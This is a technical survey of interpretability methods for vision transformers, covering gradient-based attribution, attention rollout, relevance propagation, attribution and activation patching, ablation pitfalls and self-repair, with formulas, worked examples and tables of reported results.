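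The information a model uses about an object in an image may lie outside the tokens on that object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested how a model identifies which of two coloured squares is on the left. Swapping only the tokens on the squares with those from another picture did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the surrounding background tokens as well switched it immediately. A lens might return only "background" for those surrounding tokens.

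Two experiments come closer to testing the readings themselves. In the first, Veikherman and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and increased the attention from the text to the object each question was about. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their method had found the right evidence in the image tokens, and 12% where it hadn't. So the readings give some information about what the model can use, but the intervention changed the attention and not the content of the tokens.

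Banayeeanzade and colleagues did change the content. They calculated the direction g in which an image token must move to make a chosen word more likely, moved the token along it, and let the ordinary model continue with all its attention restored. If S is the word's current score and S\* the desired one, the edited token is

h′ = h + g (S\* − S) / (‖g‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On artificial pictures of simple shapes, the edits shifted the model's answers towards the new concept more than edits based on other lenses did. But they chose g because it changes the output, so this shows that an image token can steer the answer, not that the model was relying on the concept that the lens had read there.

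The missing test would take an image token that LatentLens reads as "clocks" at layer 2, move it towards the stored vectors for "windows", and check whether the caption then mentions windows. As controls, an equally large move in a random direction and a move towards "windows" in a dead token should not have this effect. Repeating the test at every layer would show the layers at which the content LatentLens reads affects the caption. Krojer and colleagues expect that such edits would often change the caption, but say the experiments still need to be run rigorously.

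## Tracing a prediction back through early layers with gradients and attention

Testing whether the model uses something in a layer by changing it takes one run per change, and ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens of 768 numbers at each of its 12 layers. Gradients and attention weights need much less computation, because one pass through the network gives a score for every token or feature.

Attribution scores can support claims about part of the input, such as "the patch with the beak mattered", or about a component of the network, such as "the orange feature in layer 2 mattered". The first claim can be true when the second is false, for example if the beak influenced the prediction through its shape and not its colour. Claims about patches are easier to check, since one can cover a patch, and most tests of attributions in vision transformers check only those.

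### Gradient times activation

Let f be the model's score for "toucan" and h a vector somewhere in the network. The gradient ∂f/∂h gives the change in f for a tiny change in each entry of h. Multiplying it by the activation itself gives the score

score(h) = Σ_d h_d · ∂f/∂h_d

This is an attribution to the input if h holds the pixels of a patch, and an attribution to a component if h is a token or a feature in layer 3 of 12.

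*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that in classic convolutional networks these scores, plus similar scores for the biases, add up exactly to the output. In transformers they don't, mainly because of two operations.

The first is layer normalisation. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so a small step along the vector has no effect on the output, and gradient times activation is almost exactly zero. In ViT-B/16, the class token's final vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the 12 layers add to it. If each of these parts is scored with the gradient at the final vector, the scores must add up to about zero, however confident the prediction. A negative score for layer 2 may therefore simply offset positive scores from other layers.

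The second operation is multiplication, which occurs in attention when the weights multiply the values. For f = x · x, the gradient is 2x, so gradient times activation gives 2x², twice the output. The error compounds over a chain of such steps, so a toy network that squared its input 12 times in a row would get a score 4,096 times its output.

LibraGrad corrects the gradients without changing the network's predictions. On the backward pass, it treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, and makes similar changes to the other non-linear steps. When Mehri and colleagues left out the layer normalisation correction in one model, EVA2-S, they lost nearly all of the improvement on a test that covers patches. They lost much less when they left out the attention correction.

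The correction holds the attention weights constant, so it credits a feature only for information that later heads copy, and not for changing where those heads attend. This matters for early layers because some of their features may work mainly by directing attention. The position features that Mannes and colleagues found after layer 2 of 12 are plausible candidates, and a corrected gradient could badly underestimate their importance.

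### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses no gradients. It averages the attention weights of all heads in layer l into one matrix A^l, mixes this with the identity matrix I to allow for the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

R = Â^12 · Â^11 · … · Â^1, where Â^l = ½ A^l + ½ I

The class token's row of R then gives each patch's supposed share in the prediction.

No class appears in this formula, so the map for "toucan" is the same as the map for "cucumber". The formula also leaves out the values that the heads copy and everything the feed-forward blocks do. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes rollout's noisy maps in vision transformers to its neglect of skip connections and non-linear activations, although the formula above does include skip connections, with a fixed weight of one half. The review also describes experiments on language tasks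 in which very different attention weights led to virtually the same prediction.

Rollout gives the skip connection a fixed weight of one half, which becomes a problem over many layers. If attention were spread evenly, rollout would trace only about 0.5% of a patch token's content after layer 12 to its own patch, hardly more than to any other. Real attention is less even, but Rathjens and colleagues found that noise inserted into some tokens before layer 1 still appeared in exactly those patches of the reconstruction after layer 12. The skip connections in ViT-B/16 probably preserve much more of each patch than this fixed weight implies.

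### Tokens that stop describing their patch

Rollout also assumes that a patch token still represents its patch in later layers. Darcet and colleagues showed in 2024 that in several vision transformers, a few tokens in uniform areas, such as a plain background, develop abnormally long vectors, lose the local content of their patch and store information about the whole image.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the cause of the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The vectors appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6 of 12, and fewer than ten neurons seem to be responsible. The researchers could move the long vectors to any patch they chose by copying these neurons' highest activation there and setting the neurons to zero everywhere else. In the 24-layer DINOv2-L, a linear classifier on one long-vector token identified the ImageNet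 class 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token.

Darcet and colleagues trained the model with extra tokens, called registers, to hold this global information. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining by moving the long vectors into one added blank token. The information has to be stored somewhere, because switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

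The long vectors appear only after the early layers, both here and in the DINOv2-L that Ma and colleagues studied, so an early token still describes its own patch. But a method that works backwards has to pass through the later layers first. If the class token takes global information from a sky token at layer 10, rollout gives much of the credit to that patch of sky, although the information may have come from the toucan.

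Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but the maps can still mislead. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, they let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared the result with its normal output. Patches alone gave almost the same representation in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. In the giant model, registers alone came closer than patches alone. For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between what the class token took from the patches and the layer's total output was −0.0092, meaning the two were nearly orthogonal.

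The same thing can happen without registers. In the giant model, the class token was already close to its final state before the last layer and received most of its content through the skip connection. The last attention map shows only what the last layer reads, so in such a model it misses where the class token gathered most of its information. Lappe and Giese found no such problem in the base-size model, which most studies of early layers use.

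### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, input a_i contributes a_i w_ij to output j and receives the same share of that output's relevance R_j:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) R_j

The total should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the scores in layer 1 still add up to the prediction.

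Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. If O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip is the output for token j, AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. Entry p of token i's value vector gets

R(V_ip) = Σ_j ( A_ji V_ip / 2 O_jp ) R_jp

The other half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so unlike LibraGrad, AttnLRP can credit a feature for directing attention.

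The division produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to an output of 0.1 that has a relevance of 1. They receive relevances of 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but LRP then has to distribute these much larger scores through the next layer down. LRP implementations limit this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost as a result. Early layers come last in this process, so their scores can contain errors from every later layer.

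Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions on 100 images. For AttnLRP, the gap averaged 13.6 over seven models, ranging from 2.2 for EVA2-S to 38.2 for BEiT2-L. With LibraGrad and the bias terms included, it was 0.0 in every model, as their proof requires. An exact total doesn't guarantee that each attribution is right, since assigning the whole output to a random patch would also give an exact total.

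### Checking the maps

Mehri and colleagues therefore also covered the patches in 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and measured how quickly a ViT-B's predictions changed. A higher score on this test is better.

| Method | Ordinary gradients or none | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | – |
| Attention rollout | 35.4 | – |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | – |
| Raw attention | 44.6 | – |
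| Input times gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |

Rollout did worse than the raw attention it is meant to improve on. AttnLRP's results ranged from far above random in EVA2-S (63.5 against 21.2) to barely above it in FlexiViT-L (21.8 against 19.2).

FullGrad+ did best, but we learn little about early layers from it. It computes gradient times activation at the input of every layer, then sums these terms and the bias scores into one map. The map might rank the patches well even if the early terms were mostly noise.

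A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the trained weights of a convolutional network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys the prediction, so a map that explains the prediction should change too. Plain gradients passed this test, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers.

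Rollout always fails the first step of this check, because randomising the output head doesn't change the attention weights. Multiplying the gradient by the activation is also risky, because early tokens still contain nearly the whole photograph. Even a random gradient multiplied by them may give a map in which the toucan is visible.

Randomisation is just as useful for testing features. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. This is another reason not to treat a readable edge feature in layer 1 as evidence that an attribution to it is correct.

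### Estimating the effect of a change

Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a component had a different activation. Let a be its activation for the original input and a′ the new one, taken from another input or from an average. The estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

The exact method, activation patching, inserts a′ and runs the rest of the network separately for each component. The estimate takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

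The estimate treats f as linear between a and a′. For example, if the output is max(0, x − 1) and x falls from 3 to 0, the output drops by 2, from 2 to 0. The gradient is 1 at x = 3, which gives an estimated drop of 3, and 0 at x = 0, which gives an estimated drop of 0. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which input is used to compute the gradient.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path. Here the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 gives the correct drop of 2. But the averaging takes many passes instead of one.

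Such errors are common in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of connections in a language model. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the exact effects.

Missing an important component is worse than overrating one, because nobody will follow it up. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, describe two ways in which this happens:

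- **Saturated attention.** If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in a query or key has almost no effect, and the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still redirect the head. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only from there on.
- **Cancellation.** A component may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. If the true effects are +5 and −4, an error of 1 in either can make the total vanish. AtP\* randomly drops parts of the backward pass, so that the two paths don't always cancel.

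The second problem is probably more common in early layers, because their outputs can reach the prediction along many more paths. To check for missed effects, Kramár and colleagues set aside the high-scoring components and run exact patching on random groups of the rest. This puts a statistical limit on the size of any remaining effect.

### Is the error larger in early layers?

One would expect it to be, since a change in layer 1 passes through every later layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the estimate into two parts. If δ = a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, then

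error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first part measures how strongly the output curves along the change, and one extra backward pass is enough to compute it. The remainder depends on how much that curvature itself varies along the way. (In the max(0, x − 1) example the curvature is zero at both ends, so this correction would not help. The non-linear functions in most transformers are smooth, which makes it more useful there.)

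The results by depth all come from language models, and they don't agree:

| Model | What the researchers compared | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | variation in curvature | falls steadily, from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.0001 in layer 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | variation in curvature | no clear trend, with isolated peaks in layers 3 and 7 |
| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | predicted relative error of influential heads | highest in layers 11 to 15 |

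The first two rows cover only the remainder, the error left after the correction. GPT-2 fits the expectation, but Pythia's least reliable estimates are in the middle of the network, in the layers that contribute most to the task Zhang and Wang tested.

Attribution patching is also known to do badly on the first layer's feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small, which works as an extension of the word embedding. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in the formula with a coefficient from LRP, which brought the estimates for this block much closer to exact patching. The improvement was larger for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP's rule for attention, like LibraGrad's, treats the attention weights as constants.

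The kind of component seems to matter more than its depth. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. For feed-forward neurons, it was 35.2% when Zhang and Wang changed the neuron's input and 4.3% when they changed its output. Only the neuron's non-linearity lies between its input and output, so this difference suggests that the non-linearity causes most of the error for neurons. Zhang and Wang argue instead that most of the error across components comes from the rest of the network.

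Averaging over more examples doesn't necessarily remove the error, because a component's score can be wrong in the same direction each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error and that their scores were consistently wrong in the same direction across prompts. Because this bias was predictable, they could measure the exact effects on a few prompts and correct for each component's typical error, which reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on one task. The same approach should work for the early layers of a vision transformer, where a few hundred exact measurements would show which components have misleading scores.

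### Circuits of features in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* contains the most direct test of component attributions in vision transformers. Its researchers used the same sparse autoencoder features that people had rated for readability, and estimated how much a feature u in one layer affects the class score through a feature d in the next:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

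Here m is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. They chose the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the preceding layer that affected those most strongly, and continued back to the first layer to get a circuit with k features per layer.

To test a circuit, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets all other features to their median values and calculates

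faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(full model) − m(empty) )

This measure is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the class score, and 0 if it does no better than setting every feature to its median. The published percentages are areas under a curve covering circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, on 1,500 ImageNet images. A figure of 94% therefore doesn't mean that a particular small circuit reproduces 94% of the score. Even random circuits get 25% to 30%, since the largest ones contain nearly every feature.

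| How the circuit was chosen | ViT features | ViT neurons | DINOv2 features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 24.9% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 26.3% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Gradients corrected with LibraGrad | 94.1% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

With ordinary gradients, the circuits of neurons were hardly better than random ones. Correcting the gradients raised faithfulness from 26.3% to 61.4% for neurons and from 74.2% to 94.1% for features. The network and the images were the same, so the earlier failure lay in the attribution method and not in the layers. (For neurons in CLIP, the correction achieved almost nothing, with a rise from 30.2% to 32.4%.)

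Early layers do affect this result, because if the circuit lacked the early features that later ones depend on, the later ones would not activate and the score would fall. But the test restricts all layers at once and gives one number for the whole circuit, so it can't show how well the features in layers 1 to 4 were chosen. Many other sets of early features might have worked as well. A fairer test of the attribution scores in the early layers would restrict only those layers and compare the chosen features with random ones.

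The researchers also tested whether the links between features are real by removing a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much its features in later layers weakened. The average drop was 48.6% with ordinary gradients, 54.5% with corrected gradients and 35.6% for random circuits. The gain from correcting the gradients is much smaller here than the gain in faithfulness, and it too is an average over all layers.

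Two further simplifications particularly affect early features. The method averages each feature over all tokens, so it loses the location of a feature that fires in a single patch. Because LibraGrad holds the attention weights constant, the circuits can also leave out early features that mainly direct attention.

Within these limits, some circuits are easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate from layer 0 to layer 5, a detector for round shapes also appears in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. In another circuit, a curve detector in layer 3 builds on colour contrasts in layer 0, lines in layer 1 and a simpler curve in layer 2.

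Other circuits include parts that nobody can name. For example, a feature in layer 3 that responds to the left side of objects depends on position detectors in layers 0 and 1 and on the "error term" of layer 2, the part of the vectors that the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers can measure the error term's effect as they would any feature's, and the score may well be right, but the error term has no top-activating patches or label to explain what it contributes.

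## Removing or swapping early-layer activity to test attributions

A researcher can measure how much an error term, or any other part of a layer that nobody can interpret, matters by changing it, running the rest of the network again and comparing the output with that of the normal run. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average over many images. *Activation patching* replaces it with the same component's output for a different image. These methods work as well for an uninterpretable head in layer 2 of 12 as for a dog detector in layer 11. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads of a 12-layer CLIP encoder in turn, without identifying what any of them represented. Removing a single head sometimes improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2%.

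In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used activation patching on a 12-layer ViT-B/32 that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. They ran the model on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape missing. When they moved the missing shape's token from the first run into the second, the model's count changed from 1 to 2, but only when they patched early layers.

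This result is weak evidence about what the early layers do. Before layer 1, a patch token depends only on its patch and position, so swapping it amounts to pasting the shape into the picture. Testing a block requires swapping only what that block adds to the token.

Patching can also work by repair. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adding noise to all the image tokens of a vision-language model until its answers are no better than chance, then restoring one component at a time to its normal value. If Δ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, then

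indirect effect = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, while restoring it tests whether it is enough to recover the answer. The results differ when two components carry the same information, because removing either one alone changes nothing, but restoring either one alone may fully recover the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, (edge, class), and starts at (0, 0). An early block detects an edge and writes (2, 0). A later block reads the edge value e and adds (−e, 1.5e), which here is (−2, 3). The final state is (0, 3). With output weights of (0.5, 1), the output is 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.

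The early block's direct effect is what it wrote multiplied by the output weights, 0.5 × 2 = 1. But without the early block, the later block detects no edge and adds nothing, so the output falls from 3 to 0.

| | Early block | Later block |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 2 |
| Total effect (drop in output when removed) | 3 | 2 |

The direct effects add up to the output, but the total effects add up to 5 because most of the output requires both blocks. The total effects therefore can't be treated as shares of the prediction.

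When later blocks erase what an early block wrote, the early block's direct effect depends on weights that don't influence the prediction, so it can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. In this example, the later block always erases the edge, so the final edge value is always 0 and its output weight never matters. Changing that weight to −0.5 wouldn't change the model's behaviour, but it would make the early block's direct effect −1, as if the block opposed the class.

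### Erasure in trained networks

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a close match to this example in a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output b is still present in the residual stream a:

projection ratio = a · b / ‖b‖²

In the worked example, the ratio for the early block is 1 after it writes and 0 after the later block responds. For one head in the first layer of the language model, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the six heads, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads were responding to what the early head had written.

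They then looked for words that the early head seemed to make more likely. In a sentence about a cupboard, according to direct attribution, the head made "bottom" more likely than "top". But the attribution was the same when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so the effect can't have been based on the sentence. This is one head in one small model, so it shows that direct attribution can go wrong in this way but not how often it does.

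Later work suggests that the problem is common in early layers. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied a 12-layer language model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A vector written into the stream before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. Direct contributions also largely cancel. Across 18 language models, those against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Oskin needed only dozens of components to account for the net contribution, although a prediction seems to depend on thousands if the signs are ignored.

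The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. When Sanghavi transferred the distance signal at layer 1 of 12, 0.6% of the effect remained at layer 12, compared with 18% after a transfer at layer 8. The difference suggests erasure, though it could again come from using a separate probe for each layer. The projection ratio avoids this problem and needs only the stored activations of a normal run, so checking every early head of a ViT with it would take little compute.

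### Direct and second-order effects in CLIP

Direct effects are also a poor guide to the neurons in CLIP's feed-forward blocks. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) note that these blocks add almost the same thing to the output for every image, and that most of the direct contributions come from late attention layers. They therefore measured a slightly longer path, from a neuron through any one later attention head to the output. For a neuron in layer l, this second-order effect is

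φ = Σ p_i · a_i · (P W w), summed over all later heads and all tokens i

Here p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, and a_i is the attention weight from the class token to that token in the later head. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the image. It passes the vector w that the neuron writes through the head's matrix W, then uses P to project the result into CLIP's joint image-text space.

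If the later block in the worked example were an attention head, the early block would have a second-order effect of 2. Adding its direct effect of 1 gives the correct total of 3. If the later block were a feed-forward block, the second-order effect would be 0, because the formula only includes paths through attention.

In a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy fell most when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of layers 8 to 10 with their averages. This test may understate the importance of early neurons, because they can reach the output by far more routes than the formula covers. A neuron in layer 11 has two blocks after it, and its signal can pass through or skip each of them, which gives four routes. The direct and second-order effects cover two of these. A neuron in layer 1 has 22 blocks after it and about 4.2 million routes, of which the two effects cover 12. Most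 of these routes probably carry very little, but early neurons may still score low mainly because the method counts only short paths.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, extended the approach to versions of CLIP with a convolutional encoder. They split each neuron's effect by attention head, so one neuron for butterflies, for instance, includes a path specific to butterflies on clothing. They analyse only the last convolutional block and the attention layer after it, so early layers get no score. They exclude the early layers because a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, follows every addition in these networks, so the final output is not a sum of the layers' outputs.

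### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can credit an early layer for effects that arrive after many steps. It is a trained substitute for a network's feed-forward blocks. At each layer i, it turns the input of the feed-forward block into a sparse list of feature activations z_i. It then predicts the output of the block at layer j from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

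ŷ_j = Σ z_i W_(i→j), summed over all layers i up to j

Each term in this sum is the contribution of one source layer, however many blocks lie between i and j. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained such models on two 12-layer CLIP encoders. The best-performing version had at most 128 active features per token in each layer.

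Early blocks were among the easiest to imitate. In ViT-B/32, the transcoder explained at least 96% of the variance in layers 0 and 11 (counting from 0), but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the real feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and measured accuracy on ImageNet-100, where the original model scored 80.4%:

| Layers replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
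|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 7–11 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| 3–11 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 0–11 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The transcoder can replace every block for the class token, but only the late blocks for the patch tokens. The success with the class token is weak evidence about early layers, because in a supervised ViT-B/16 they add relatively little to that token. The failure with patch tokens is more informative. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, adding layers 0 to 2 to the replaced range caused a further drop of 3.7 points, even though the transcoder imitates layer 0 almost perfectly there. Small errors in early patch tokens evidently affect the final result. However, every replaced range ended at the last layer, so we can't tell how much damage replacing only the early layers would do.

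Chatzoudis and colleagues scored each source layer with the same projection ratio, now taken between that layer's contribution and the whole reconstruction. For patch tokens, the reconstruction of a layer's output came mostly from that layer's own contribution. For the class token, many layers contributed, and some early ones scored as high as the target layer or higher.

They tested these scores on the last layer. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 source layers gave 80.6% on ImageNet-100, the same as keeping all 12, while removing only the highest-scoring layer gave 74.9%. They conclude that a few layers dominate the final representation.

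But the test changed only the output of the last feed-forward block. The other 11 blocks ran as usual, and their outputs were still in the residual stream. The experiment shows that features from the top four source layers are enough to imitate one late block. A source layer outside those four could still be essential to the model, as the early block is in the worked example.

The results on CIFAR-100 are also less clear. Accuracy was 61.3% with all 12 layers, 60.0% with only the top four, and 59.7% with only the top one removed, so keeping the top four was barely better than removing the top one. The test would be more convincing with two controls, one that keeps four random layers and one that removes the last feed-forward block's output altogether. If accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed near 80% without that output, then recovering it with four layers would be weak evidence for the attributions.

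### Does a low score mean low importance?

Removing whole blocks is a more direct test. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, scored each block by how much it changes the direction of the tokens passing through it, then removed the blocks with the lowest scores. In a 12-block ViT-Base, removing the lowest-scoring block reduced ImageNet accuracy by 7 points from 80.3%, and removing four blocks reduced it to 3.3%. The block that changes token direction the least can therefore still matter a great deal for accuracy.

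DINOv2-Giant, a much deeper model, lost less accuracy, keeping 98.4% of it without ten of its 40 blocks. It kept only 83.7% when Viespoli and Nanni removed ten attention blocks and left the feed-forward blocks in place, although this removes less of the network. One possible reason is that the ten came from different layers, since they ranked the attention blocks separately. Another is that a feed-forward block does more harm than good when it no longer gets the input it was trained on.

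How scores vary with depth can also depend on how a model was trained. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, used integrated gradients to find the most influential neurons in two 12-layer models with almost the same architecture. One had learned from labels and the other by filling in missing parts of images, and both were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The distribution of influential neurons across layers in one model was almost the reverse of that in the other. This may be a real difference, but Wang and colleagues suspect that scoring neurons one at a time misses how information passes between layers. They propose scoring a path of neurons jointly, but their method always selects one neuron per layer, so finding an early neuron in the path is not evidence that early layers matter.

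In OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues found some early neurons that are already active at the patches where the long vectors will later appear, and that influence neurons in later layers. A method that counts only direct effects would miss this influence.

A low direct or second-order score for an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. A small drop in accuracy after ablation is better evidence because it reflects the layer's effects through every path to the output, but it can also be misleading.

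### Unnatural replacement values

An ablation may give the later layers vectors that no image produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural vectors of a class fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and so lies outside the circle. They measured this kind of departure from the natural vectors for three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders.

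A departure from the activity that real inputs produce is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, because the output may then change as expected for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test sentence, and ran about 1.4 million interventions.

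Measuring how far the altered vector lies from natural ones is an obvious check, but on a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying which successes relied on a planted pathway. Forcing later neurons back into their normal range and seeing whether the effect disappeared worked better, although this often failed when the pathway's neurons stayed within that range.

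Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, which used a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer. Simple swaps of activity between real images are probably safer than such searches, but Liu and Chen did not study vision models.

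Even an ordinary ablation can be much stronger than intended. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare the replacement value v with a component's activations for two matching inputs from opposite classes. If m is the midpoint between the two activations, and Δ is the second minus the first, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the first input's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 replaces the activation with the other class's value. If the activations are 2 and 0, as they might be for the edge in the worked example, setting the component to zero gives a dose of −1. If they are 10 and 8, the same ablation gives a dose of −9, far outside the natural range. Two heads in layer 2 could therefore get very different ablation scores just because one has a larger constant activation. Replacing the activation with its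 average over many images is better than setting it to zero, but the dose still varies between pairs of inputs.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this after ablating whole attention layers of a language model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads:

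self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The measured self-repair was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final layer norm, because removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and the norm then scales up everything that remains.

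This formula doesn't work well for early layers. In the worked example, it gives −3 − (−1) = −2. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result like this "downstream breakage", because the later components do worse without the removed one. Removing an early component can cause both breakage and repair, and the formula gives only the difference between them.

The results of Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the later components may not be reacting to damage. Their study examined how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied these neurons' activations and measured the contributions of 81 later components. For 68 of these, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 opposed the verdict more strongly as the main signal grew. Many of them already opposed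 the verdict in the normal run, so weakening the main neurons reduces that opposition, which looks like repair.

Self-repair also affects CLIP. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the neurons of layer 9 of 12 with their averages and let later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%. When they removed only the second-order effects, without letting later layers respond, it was 29.6%. Early layers have even more blocks after them that could compensate, so an early layer may contribute a lot even if ablating it lowers accuracy only slightly.

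### Redundancy across patches

An image usually contains the same information in many places. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on pictures such as a blue banana. Patching only the last token, as is usual in language models, did not work, but patching all the tokens did, and in most of the models nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. This redundancy may also partly explain why the ViT-B/16 that Shi, Yu and Yang tested could do without its highest-scoring patches.

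Removing an early colour feature from one patch will probably change very little, even if the model relies on colour. Removing it from every patch at once is a fairer test. It is also fairer to ablate duplicate components together, such as two heads that both detect vertical edges, because ablating either one alone could make both look unimportant.

### A trustworthy score and a trustworthy description

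An ablation score reliably measures the effect of changing a component if the ablation uses a natural replacement value, covers all the patches and gives the same result on other images. The score doesn't depend on how people label the component. In the worked example, removing the early block lowers the output by 3 whether the block's first number stands for an edge, a whisker or something without a name.

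In Huang and Chang's counting experiments, how accurately a probe could read the count from a token did not match how much the token affected the model's answer. They took a shape that was present in both pictures and copied its middle-layer token from the run with two shapes into the run with one. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover the count from such tokens only poorly. In the last layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but swapping the tokens had no effect.

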